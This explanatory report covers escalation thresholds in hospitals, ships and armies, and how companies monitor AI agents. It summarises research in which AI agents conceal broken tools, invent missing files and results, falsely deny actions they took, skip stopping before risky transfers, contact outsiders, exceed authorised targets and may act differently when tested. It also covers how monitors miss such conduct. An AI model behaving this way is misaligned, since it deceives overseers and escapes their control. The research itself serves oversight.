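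A military commander's critical information requirements are a list of what he needs to know to make the decisions he expects to face. In American doctrine, the list covers both the enemy and the commander's own forces. A commander who may have to send in his reserve could ask to be told at once if the enemy crosses a certain bridge, or if either of his forward companies loses a third of its vehicles. Once he has committed the reserve, staff can drop both items. Tying the list to decisions keeps it short, but the list can't cover a decision the commander has not foreseen. The finance director of the packaging company, for example, is unlikely to have listed a three-year contract for cardboard boxes.

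British hospitals use NEWS2, a score that the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, and gives each 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is. A patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more points. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review, and 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by staff trained in critical care.

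Because NEWS2 adds points together, it can detect a patient who is slightly unwell in several ways. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen level of 94% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1) scores 7, although no single measurement gets the maximum of 3. A company could use the same method for the forty contracts that each stayed within the packaging agent's limit.

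| Rule | Event | Recipient | Deadline | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | A legal list of events | The NRC's operations centre | One, four or eight hours | Use any channel that works, and keep reporting changes |
| Master's standing orders | Listed conditions, and expected signs that fail to appear | The master | At once | If in doubt, call; meanwhile, act to keep the ship safe |
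| Commander's critical information requirements | Facts that bear on an expected decision | The commander | Usually at once, as his orders specify | Depends on his orders |
| NEWS2 | A total score, or 3 points on one measurement | Ward doctors, or a critical care team at 7 or more | Urgent or immediate, depending on the score | A worried nurse may call whatever the score |

All four rules mainly require notification. An officer or nurse who had to wait for approval before acting could lose the ship or the patient.

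### When an event is worth a leader's attention

A simple calculation shows how low the threshold for telling a leader about an event should be. Let p be the chance that knowing about the event would change her decision, B the loss she would then avoid, and c the value of the attention this would take. Telling her brings an average benefit of p × B, so it is worthwhile if p × B is greater than c, or equivalently if p is greater than c/B.

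Suppose that interrupting a chief executive for 15 minutes costs the company $500, and that telling her about a problem might let her avoid a loss of $1 million. Staff should tell her if the chance that she would do anything differently is at least 500/1,000,000, which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the possible loss is $10,000, the threshold rises to 5%.

B usually shrinks with time, so a threshold needs a deadline. The finance director had 14 days to cancel the packaging contract, so telling her on day 13 was worth nearly as much as telling her on day 1, but telling her on day 15 was worth very little. Less urgent matters can go into a regular summary, which lowers c because she reads many items at one sitting. A summary also lowers p, because she may mistake an important line for a routine one, as she did with "packaging supply terms extended".

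Leveson and Thomas would object to using p, because they distrust estimates of likelihood for new systems, where the past is a poor guide. They write that "few effective crystal balls exist". But staff often need only a rough estimate of p. If the threshold is 0.05%, it makes no difference whether p is 1% or 20%, since both are above it. The objection is stronger if nobody can say whether p is one in a hundred or one in a million, because the threshold lies between them.

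In practice, the delegate who has to estimate p often knows little about the leader's decisions. The packaging clerk, for example, would have put p at zero. Fixed thresholds spare the delegate this estimate by replacing p and B with something she can observe, such as a total commitment above $250,000. But the company will sometimes escalate a harmless contract for $300,000 and miss a ruinous one for $200,000.

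### Why a good monitor still produces mostly false alarms

The calculation changes when a monitor produces many alerts a day. Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 matter. A monitor that catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will find 9 of the 10, along with about 1,000 harmless actions. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is about an action that matters, because harmless actions are so much more common.

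The company can add a second review of everything the monitor flags. If this review keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts remain:

| Stage | Actions that matter | Harmless actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

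Under the simple formula, the chief executive should read all 1,009 of the monitor's daily alerts. If she would act on half of the true ones, p is about 0.45% for each alert, nine times the threshold of 0.05%. But at a quarter of an hour each, the alerts would take her 252 hours a day. The formula fails because the cost of her attention is not fixed at $500. Once her day is full, reading one alert means ignoring another, so c becomes the value of whatever she would otherwise have read. After the second review, 18 alerts would take four and a half hours, still too much for a chief executive but possible for a deputy.

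At five minutes per alert, the second review would also keep about ten people busy all day. Each stage misses some of the actions that matter, so about 2 of the 10 each day never reach anyone with authority, or nearly 700 a year.

These figures assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, so that the 90% and 1% also hold for actions the monitor has already flagged. This is optimistic, because harmless actions that the monitor wrongly flagged tend to look dangerous, and the reviewer may misjudge them too. If the reviewer lets through 20% of them instead of 1%, 200 false alerts arrive with the 8 true ones, and precision falls to about 4%. The risk of shared errors is greatest when the monitor and the reviewer are copies of one AI model. A company can test the assumption by giving the reviewer a sample of alerts that the company has already investigated.

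### The MERIT trial

Hospitals have tested whether fixed thresholds make people escalate, and whether escalation then helps. Traditionally, a nurse reported a problem to a junior doctor, who might tell a more senior one. According to *Rapid response systems*, this could take hours or days, and nurses who noticed patients getting worse lacked the authority or training to act. In 1989, Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up a medical emergency team to recognise seriously ill patients early and respond quickly.

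*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to carry on as before. Staff were to call the team if a patient breathed fewer than 5 or more than 36 times a minute, had a pulse below 40 or above 140, had a systolic blood pressure below 90, had repeated seizures, or suddenly became much less conscious. They could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient. The patient with a NEWS2 score of 7 would have met none of the numerical criteria.

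Hospitals spent four months teaching staff the criteria, put them on posters and attached them to every identity badge. The investigators then counted calls and bad outcomes for six months:

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new teams | Hospitals with them |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Any of the three outcomes below | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
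| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

The rule nearly tripled the number of calls, but no difference in outcomes was statistically significant. Staff also often failed to follow the rule. They called the team for 95% of the patients who met the criteria and had an unexpected cardiac arrest, which was itself one of the criteria. They were much less reliable when they had only warning signs, and called for just 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care.

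The trial left open whether the teams helped. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, think it most likely failed to show a benefit because it was too small. The investigators had planned to detect a 30% reduction in bad outcomes, but these were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals. They later estimated they would have needed over 100 hospitals. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from 2.4 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more, against a rate of 5.86 in the comparison hospitals.

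The criteria for calling the team may also have been poor. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, notes that fewer than half of the patients who went urgently into intensive care had met them. If staff called the team for 30% of the patients who met the criteria, they called it for fewer than 15% of all urgent admissions to intensive care. Most patients were therefore missed before the team could act, at the steps of recognising these patients and sending for the team.

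The EPOCH plan adds that in both groups of hospitals, staff referred about 90% of the patients who met the criteria to intensive care doctors. Staff could reach those doctors without calling the emergency team, so this need not conflict with the figure of 30%. If they often did, the new rule partly duplicated a route that already worked. The plan also points out that nobody knows how many patients met the criteria and came to no harm, so a hospital can't work out the precision of the rule.

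Even a modest benefit could justify the extra calls. Hospitals with the new teams had 5.6 more calls and 0.55 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 admissions. The trial could not establish that the difference in outcomes was real, but if it was, there was one fewer bad outcome for about every ten extra calls. Few hospitals would object to ten extra bedside visits if they prevented a cardiac arrest.

### Later studies of emergency teams

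Later studies look more favourable, but most have a weaker design. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* found fewer long-term deaths among surgical patients at one hospital. Staff there had 12 months to prepare, compared with four in MERIT, and made 52 calls for 1,067 patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* found lower mortality across a city's health network after the teams had operated for two years. Both studies suggest that staff take time to get into the habit of using a threshold. In 2015, Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues combined 29 studies and found about 35% fewer cardiac arrests and 13% fewer deaths among adults in hospitals with rapid response systems.

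Many studies of this kind compare a hospital before and after it introduced a team. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly from the first two months to the final six across all the hospitals taken together, although half of them had no new team. Without a comparison group, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the team. Randomised evidence remains mixed. In the EPOCH trial, reported in 2018, a warning score for children did not reduce deaths, though hospitals that used it had fewer children who became critically ill before reaching intensive care.

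Some hospitals now use two thresholds. *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards* describes the system in New South Wales, where less serious signs lead to a clinical review call and more serious ones to an emergency team call. This makes it easier to report a doubtful case, because the nurse doesn't have to summon the emergency team for it.

### Alarm fatigue

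People who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked about 12,700 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

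Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at an American children's hospital to see how such alarms affected them. On an ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms required no action. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. The study could not prove that the alarms caused the delay, because a nurse with many alarms may also have had sicker patients and more work. Still, it is fairly reasonable to ignore an alarm that requires no action 99 times out of 100, and a rule about response times is unlikely to change that habit for long.

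Alarm fatigue also affects the earlier calculation, which assumed the second reviewer would judge the thousandth alert of the day as carefully as the first. If fatigue reduces the share of true alerts the reviewer keeps from 90% to 50%, the reviewer passes on only 4 or 5 of the 10 actions that matter. With a less sensitive monitor, the reviewer might then pass on more of them. If the monitor caught 70% of the actions that matter but raised only 100 false alarms a day, the reviewer would receive 107 alerts and, if they again kept 90% of the true ones, would pass on about 6.

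## Experiments on whether AI agents report what they did

A company that relies on monitors has to pay for people or programs to read their alerts. It would be much cheaper to ask each AI agent what it did and believe the answer. Researchers can test whether that is safe in environments they build themselves. They know which tool was broken or which file was missing, so they can compare the agent's report with what happened.

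### Broken tools and missing files

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents hide failures from their users, as employees sometimes hide them from their superiors. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each with an obstacle that kept the agent from doing what the user asked. The instructions never encouraged lying. A report counted as deceptive if it made a failed task look successful, whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone.

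| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without mentioning this | 62.5% | GPT-4.1, 27.5%; Kimi K2, 97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answering without mentioning this | 76.4% | Llama 3.1 405B, 55%; Kimi K2, 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is not | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | Llama 3.1 405B, 2.5%; GLM-4.5, 90% |
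| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30%; Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | GPT-5, 0%; DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, 82.5% |

When the file did not exist, agents made up a file in 45% of cases on average. They saved it under the requested name and worked from it as if they had downloaded it. The 45% is based on lenient scoring, which counted an agent as honest if it hinted even once that the file was a placeholder.

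Models that were candid about one obstacle often concealed another, so a single honesty score would not show how a model's behaviour varies. GPT-5 always reported that a file did not exist, but did not mention a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases. Llama 3.1 405B almost never used the wrong file, but concealed nearly every failed download.

In real work, an agent can often find a legitimate way around an obstacle. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, designed 30 tasks that offered one. They then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database or a query that returned only some of the rows, and ran four models 2,100 times:

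| Model | Correct answer | Reported failure or gave no result | Confident false answer | Share of confident answers that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 8% |

The last column, calculated from the others, matters most to a manager who sees only the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4, but its answers were false about three times as often.

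Agents gave the most false answers when a tool returned only part of the data. They gave false answers in 38% of runs with this kind of fault, compared with 15% of runs where the operating system refused access to a file. One agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows. Agents rarely repeated the request to check that the data was complete. An agent that doesn't notice missing data can give a false report without trying to conceal anything.

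Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. Under typical instructions, it misled the user in 14% of cases, usually by presenting a value anyway. It never misled the user when the tool returned an error message, but it did in 45% of cases when the tool returned a success status with the value blacked out.

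This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, whose agents often concealed the error messages they received. The two studies used different models, but the tasks probably matter too. Many of Guo's tasks required the agent to choose from a list or answer in another fixed format, which made guessing easy and left no obvious place to report a failure. Sethi's model had to give the exact balance of a fictional account, which it could not guess.

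A careful check of an agent's report can still miss errors. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent that searched an archive containing 4,772 matching documents. The search tool could return at most 20, and the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent reviewed those 20 and moved on. A reviewer who compared the agent's answer with the tool's output would have found no mistake, because there was no sign of the other 4,752 in either.

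Agents that carry out scientific research also misreport their own work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites the MLR-Bench study, in which coding agents produced invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Beyond fabrication* distinguishes a number that no experiment produced from a real number that the agent attributes to the wrong experiment. A program that searches the log for each reported number would catch the first error but miss the second.

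### Instructions that help agents admit failure

Guo and colleagues told three of the more deceptive models not to guess and to report anything unusual. Concealment fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5, and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. Removing the fixed answer format also reduced concealment by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. A company that makes its agents fill in a form should therefore include a box for "I could not do this".

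An instruction to be honest had less effect in tests by Kaynar and colleagues, reducing false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It didn't help when the data was incomplete, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Letting an agent reason in writing before it acts seems to help it notice missing data. Without this step, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

Sethi and colleagues had more success when they required the model to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before each answer. The instruction listed what counted as a failure, including empty, redacted or unreadable results. Misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also worked when added to the standard instructions of three widely used programs for running agents, though less completely. With CrewAI, one of the three, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. None of the nine such programs the researchers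 examined specified what an agent should do when a tool fails.

The status line is useful to leadership because a simple program can count the failures or pass them to a person. But every tool in this benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. A company would also need to test the line on working tools to check for false alarms.

### Whether agents stop and ask

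An agent that stops to ask before a doubtful action gives its superior a chance to prevent it. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 17 models and 263 tasks, each in two versions. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. The other contains a single problem, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

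| Model | Did not properly stop when it should have | Did not carry out a sound task |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 40.9% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.0% | 23.5% |

The right-hand column overstates needless questions because it includes tasks that an agent attempted and got wrong. Still, needless questions can easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, 20 of which contain a real problem. At Claude Opus 4.7's rates, the agent would stop for about 16 of those 20 and for up to 230 of the 980 sound tasks, so fewer than one stop in ten might be necessary. At Gemini 3 Flash's rates, the agent would stop needlessly at most 81 times, but it would properly stop for only 9 of the 20 problems.

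Agents were no more careful when a mistake would do lasting damage. They refused or asked questions about as often when the task was to change something, such as sending money or deleting a file, as when it was only to produce information. Seven models cancelled a flight before mentioning that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

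In the versions with a problem, agents stopped and explained why in 60% of runs. In 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't clearly report the problem, and in 20% they went ahead. In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't. This last outcome is rare but especially dangerous, because a manager who reads the report will see no reason to undo the action. On tasks that changed something, GPT-5.1 made this false claim in about one run in ten.

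Other tests also found that models fail to ask needed questions and ask needless ones. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measured how well chat assistants asked clarifying questions. The average score was 24%, but GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models problems such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment. The models could recognise situations that called for a question, but they also asked or proposed changes when they already had enough information to act. An agent that asks more often may therefore still ask at the wrong times, and a company can't tell from the number of questions alone whether the agent knows which tasks need one.

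### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presented a way to train models to report their own misconduct. Developers usually train a model by scoring its answers, and a single score has to reflect accuracy, helpfulness, style and much else. A model can sometimes get a high score with a bad answer that looks good. OpenAI therefore had the model write a separate report, called a confession, which it scored in a different way:

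1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A further message asks it to list every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it did, and anything it was unsure about.
3. A second model scores this report only for honesty.
4. The confession's score has no effect on the reward for the original answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a violation.

The arrangement resembles the American scheme that generally spares pilots a penalty if they report their own unintentional violations. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

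OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. The model would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed if it broke instructions in half of the cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth. A manager therefore can't use the 4.4% figure to judge how far to trust a confession that reports no violations.

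Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore unlikely to help with the agent that added up half the rows and reported $32,000, since it would probably report that it had followed every instruction.

Confessions look more promising when a model has learned to cheat. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers scored higher but got worse, while its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account, backed by evidence, is easier to produce than a consistent false one. A more capable model might find false accounts easier. OpenAI also describes the work as a proof of concept that it has not tried at large scale.

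Some of the researchers who developed the method analyse the effect of training in a follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and make a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's written reasoning. Because they helped develop the method, this is not an independent test. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, warns that teaching a model to confess could in theory make it worse at its ordinary work, because both skills depend on the same internal settings. It proposes putting the ability to confess in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task.

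Models can also confess to things they did not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about faults that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these faults in response to 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. None of these models was trained with OpenAI's method, but the difference suggests that a company should measure how often a model confesses falsely before relying on its confessions.

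### Agents that discover wrongdoing by others

An agent may also discover that somebody else did something leadership would want to know about. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) examines whether an assistant tells its user about a hidden message in the material it is working on, such as text in an invoice telling it to approve the invoice without permission. An assistant that ignores the message avoids the immediate harm, but unless it also mentions the message, the company won't learn that somebody tried to manipulate its payments.

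An agent whose own user is doing something wrong has to decide whether to tell somebody else. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 frequently took drastic action in tests that combined flagrant wrongdoing by the user, access to a command line, and an instruction to take initiative. It sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police, so an organisation's leadership could learn of a problem from a reporter.

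In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied what makes such reports more likely. How often agents contacted outsiders, such as regulators, varied widely between model families. Agents did so more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

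These results suggest that which channel an agent uses to report misconduct depends heavily on how the company sets it up. A company that names an internal contact for suspected misconduct might therefore receive some reports that agents would otherwise send outside the company or not make at all. The contact should not be the manager whose results the agent helps to produce, because that manager would be in the position of Tirole's engineer.

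### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies run similar tests before they release a model, and they publish some of the results. OpenAI designed one test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to its September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

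This result concerns the model's actions, not how truthfully it reported them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, OpenAI also qualified its safety results, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, finds no convincing evidence that GPT-6 Astra follows its developers' aims better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and does not rule out that Astra is only pretending to share those aims.

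GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model failed in some tests to accurately disclose what it had done, showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when using them could be unsafe.

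The model had improved in that it was less likely to give up on a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The *AgentAbstain* results show a similar tension. Gemini 3 Flash completed more sound tasks than any other model in the table above, but it was also the worst at stopping.

These press accounts give no rates and rely heavily on a *Wall Street Journal* article and Jain's statements, so outsiders cannot judge how much worse the model had become. But OpenAI did learn of the problem from the tests while it could still cancel the release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans to train the underlying model further instead of discarding it.

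### From test results to real work

Researchers who study faulty tools cause the faults on purpose, so their results show how agents respond to a fault, not how often a company will receive a false report. If 2% of an agent's tasks involved a faulty tool, and 17% of those ended in a confident false answer, as in Kaynar's tests, about 34 of every 10,000 tasks would end in a false report. If the tools failed ten times as often, the figure would be 340. A company can estimate how often its tools fail from its own records, although failures that produce no error message are the hardest to count.

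Researchers mostly use another AI model to judge the reports, which adds some uncertainty to the results. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs into detailed types of failure, the models agreed on only 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when the only options were a correct answer, a false one and an honest failure. Simple judgements about whether a report matches the facts are therefore more reliable than judgements about why an agent went wrong.

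Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of some safety evaluations. It found that o3 and its later models reasoned more about features of the test situation as training went on. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, published rates of concealment are too low. They could also be too high, because an agent that takes a task for an exercise may treat an invented file as an acceptable placeholder, when it would have reported the problem to a real customer.

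Most of these results also come from models that companies have since replaced. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but OpenAI now has GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5. Later models are not reliably better. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse at it, though they completed more tasks.

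A company can get more relevant evidence by testing its own agents whenever it changes the model. For example, it could disable one tool in a copy of its purchasing system, make another tool return only half of its records without an error message, and ask the agent for its usual report. Someone who knows about both faults can then check whether the finance director would have learned of them from the report.

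## How deployed AI agents are monitored, and what records and surveys show

A company can supervise its agents' daily work by logging what they do, deciding which actions need permission, having AI models read the transcripts, and condensing the results into reports for managers. Some AI companies have published records of how this works. Surveys cover many more organisations, but they rely on what staff say about their own employers.

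### Logs tied to an identity and an owner

A useful log contains the instructions an agent received, each tool it used, the settings it chose and the results. It must also identify the agent. If the packaging company's agent signs contracts through the purchasing clerk's account, the log will name the clerk as the signer. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, proposes that each agent present its own credentials instead of its user's, with proof of what the user has authorised it to do.

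Many agents exist only for minutes, which makes them harder to identify than staff. An agent may split a task among several helper agents and delete them afterwards. Unless the company records which agent created each helper, and on whose authority, an investigator may be unable to trace a helper's actions to any person.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 AI governance specialists, mostly about companies that are rapidly adding agents. Nearly all wanted to start with an inventory that lists who owns each agent, where it runs and whether it is active. Some companies let employees without technical training build agents, and have ended up with thousands of them and little oversight.

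An interviewee in healthcare described a problem that an ordinary log would not show. If a doctor who is allowed to see patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who is not, the colleague can get the records by asking the agent, because it works with the doctor's access. The log would show only that the agent opened records it had permission to open. To detect the problem, the company would also have to record who asked the agent for them.

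The interviewees also wanted "decision traces", which include an agent's written reasoning. Elsayed and Jones call these a "gold-mine" for finding faults. But Anthropic research suggests that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, so a trace is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

A log helps only with recording what an agent did. Naming an owner for each agent also helps with reporting it, because anyone who finds a problem knows whom to tell. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that the owner should be the business leader who approved the agent's use. The head of security would be responsible for the agent's limits and for how quickly someone can stop it. This is fair to the security team, but a business leader who has promised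 savings from the agent may keep quiet about its faults, so the head of security must be able to report to leadership without going through that person.

### Acting alone, notifying and asking permission

A company also has to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which it must report, and which need approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) rates agents on two five-level scales. The first measures autonomy, from an agent that carries out single commands to one that a person only watches. The second measures what an agent can reach and change, which the paper calls agency. At the lowest level, an agent can only work on text it is given. At higher levels, it can read outside sources, then create drafts and pending records, and finally make payments or submissions that are hard to undo.

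Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent can change, the less it should do alone. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries could run almost unsupervised, because it cannot alter any official record. One that files contracts usually could not. The packaging company might apply the idea like this:

| What the agent does | How hard it is to undo | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compares suppliers' prices | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
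| Drafts a contract for a person to check | Easy | Act alone |
| Signs an order for one month, up to $50,000 | Possible, at some cost | Act, then notify the head of purchasing |
| Signs a contract for more than three months | Hard, and perhaps impossible after 14 days | Get the finance director's approval first |

Such rules set out in advance which actions are consequential and who must be told about them, so they help with both recognising these actions and reporting them. The rule in the last row would have caught the three-year contract, but only if someone had realised beforehand that a contract's length matters. Like the agent's monthly limit, these rules also miss harm that accumulates over many actions. One-month orders of $50,000 with each of forty suppliers would commit the company to $2 million without any approval.

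Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, anything beyond limits the user has set, and unusual behaviour. The last trigger might catch forty orders in one night, but somebody still has to program what counts as unusual, as Taylor had to do for his assistant.

An agent can stop at a fixed point in its work, or whenever it judges that it should. Safin and Balta recommend fixed checkpoints for steps that the company knows in advance need review, and leaving other stops to the agent's judgement. A fixed checkpoint works even if the agent sees nothing wrong, while the other kind of stop relies on the agent to recognise when one is needed. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, agents failed to stop properly in about two fifths of the cases where they should have.

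### What people do with approval prompts

Approval protects a company only if the approver reads what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some involved Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Others came from agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, for which the researchers could see only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool).

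| Measure | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Stretches of Claude Code's work that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |

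Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but now watch and step in rather than approve each step. The rise in interruptions supports this, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. By contrast, Anthropic's own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025. Their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

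The reasons users interrupt Claude matter more to leadership than how often they do it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about an action the user had not permitted. Users evidently notice when the work is going badly for them, but they may be less likely to notice an action that harms somebody else while their own task goes well.

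Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, as is often assumed. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were dangerous, users who refused 700 might have caught all 10 or none. A company could test this by inserting a few dangerous requests in a safe copy of its system and counting how many get through.

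Anthropic has since offered an "auto mode" in which software, instead of the user, approves or blocks most actions. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions for the agent in material it reads.

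None of these records show what the user, who is usually a software developer, passes on to others. Anthropic can count how often users stopped Claude, but not how often they told their managers why.

### AI models that read transcripts

Nobody can read every transcript of a busy agent, so companies have AI models read them first. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. The software that runs the agent saves its instructions, actions and results, and often its written reasoning.
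2. A second model, the monitor, receives this transcript and a description of what the agent must not do.
3. The monitor flags conduct that seems to break these rules, and may pause the agent.
4. A person reads the flagged passage and decides what to do.

Monitoring helps organisations notice what agents do, but it helps them recognise consequential actions only if the monitor's instructions describe those actions. A monitor with no instructions about long contracts would probably not flag the packaging agent's work. Monitoring also produces false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct ones when harmful actions are rare.

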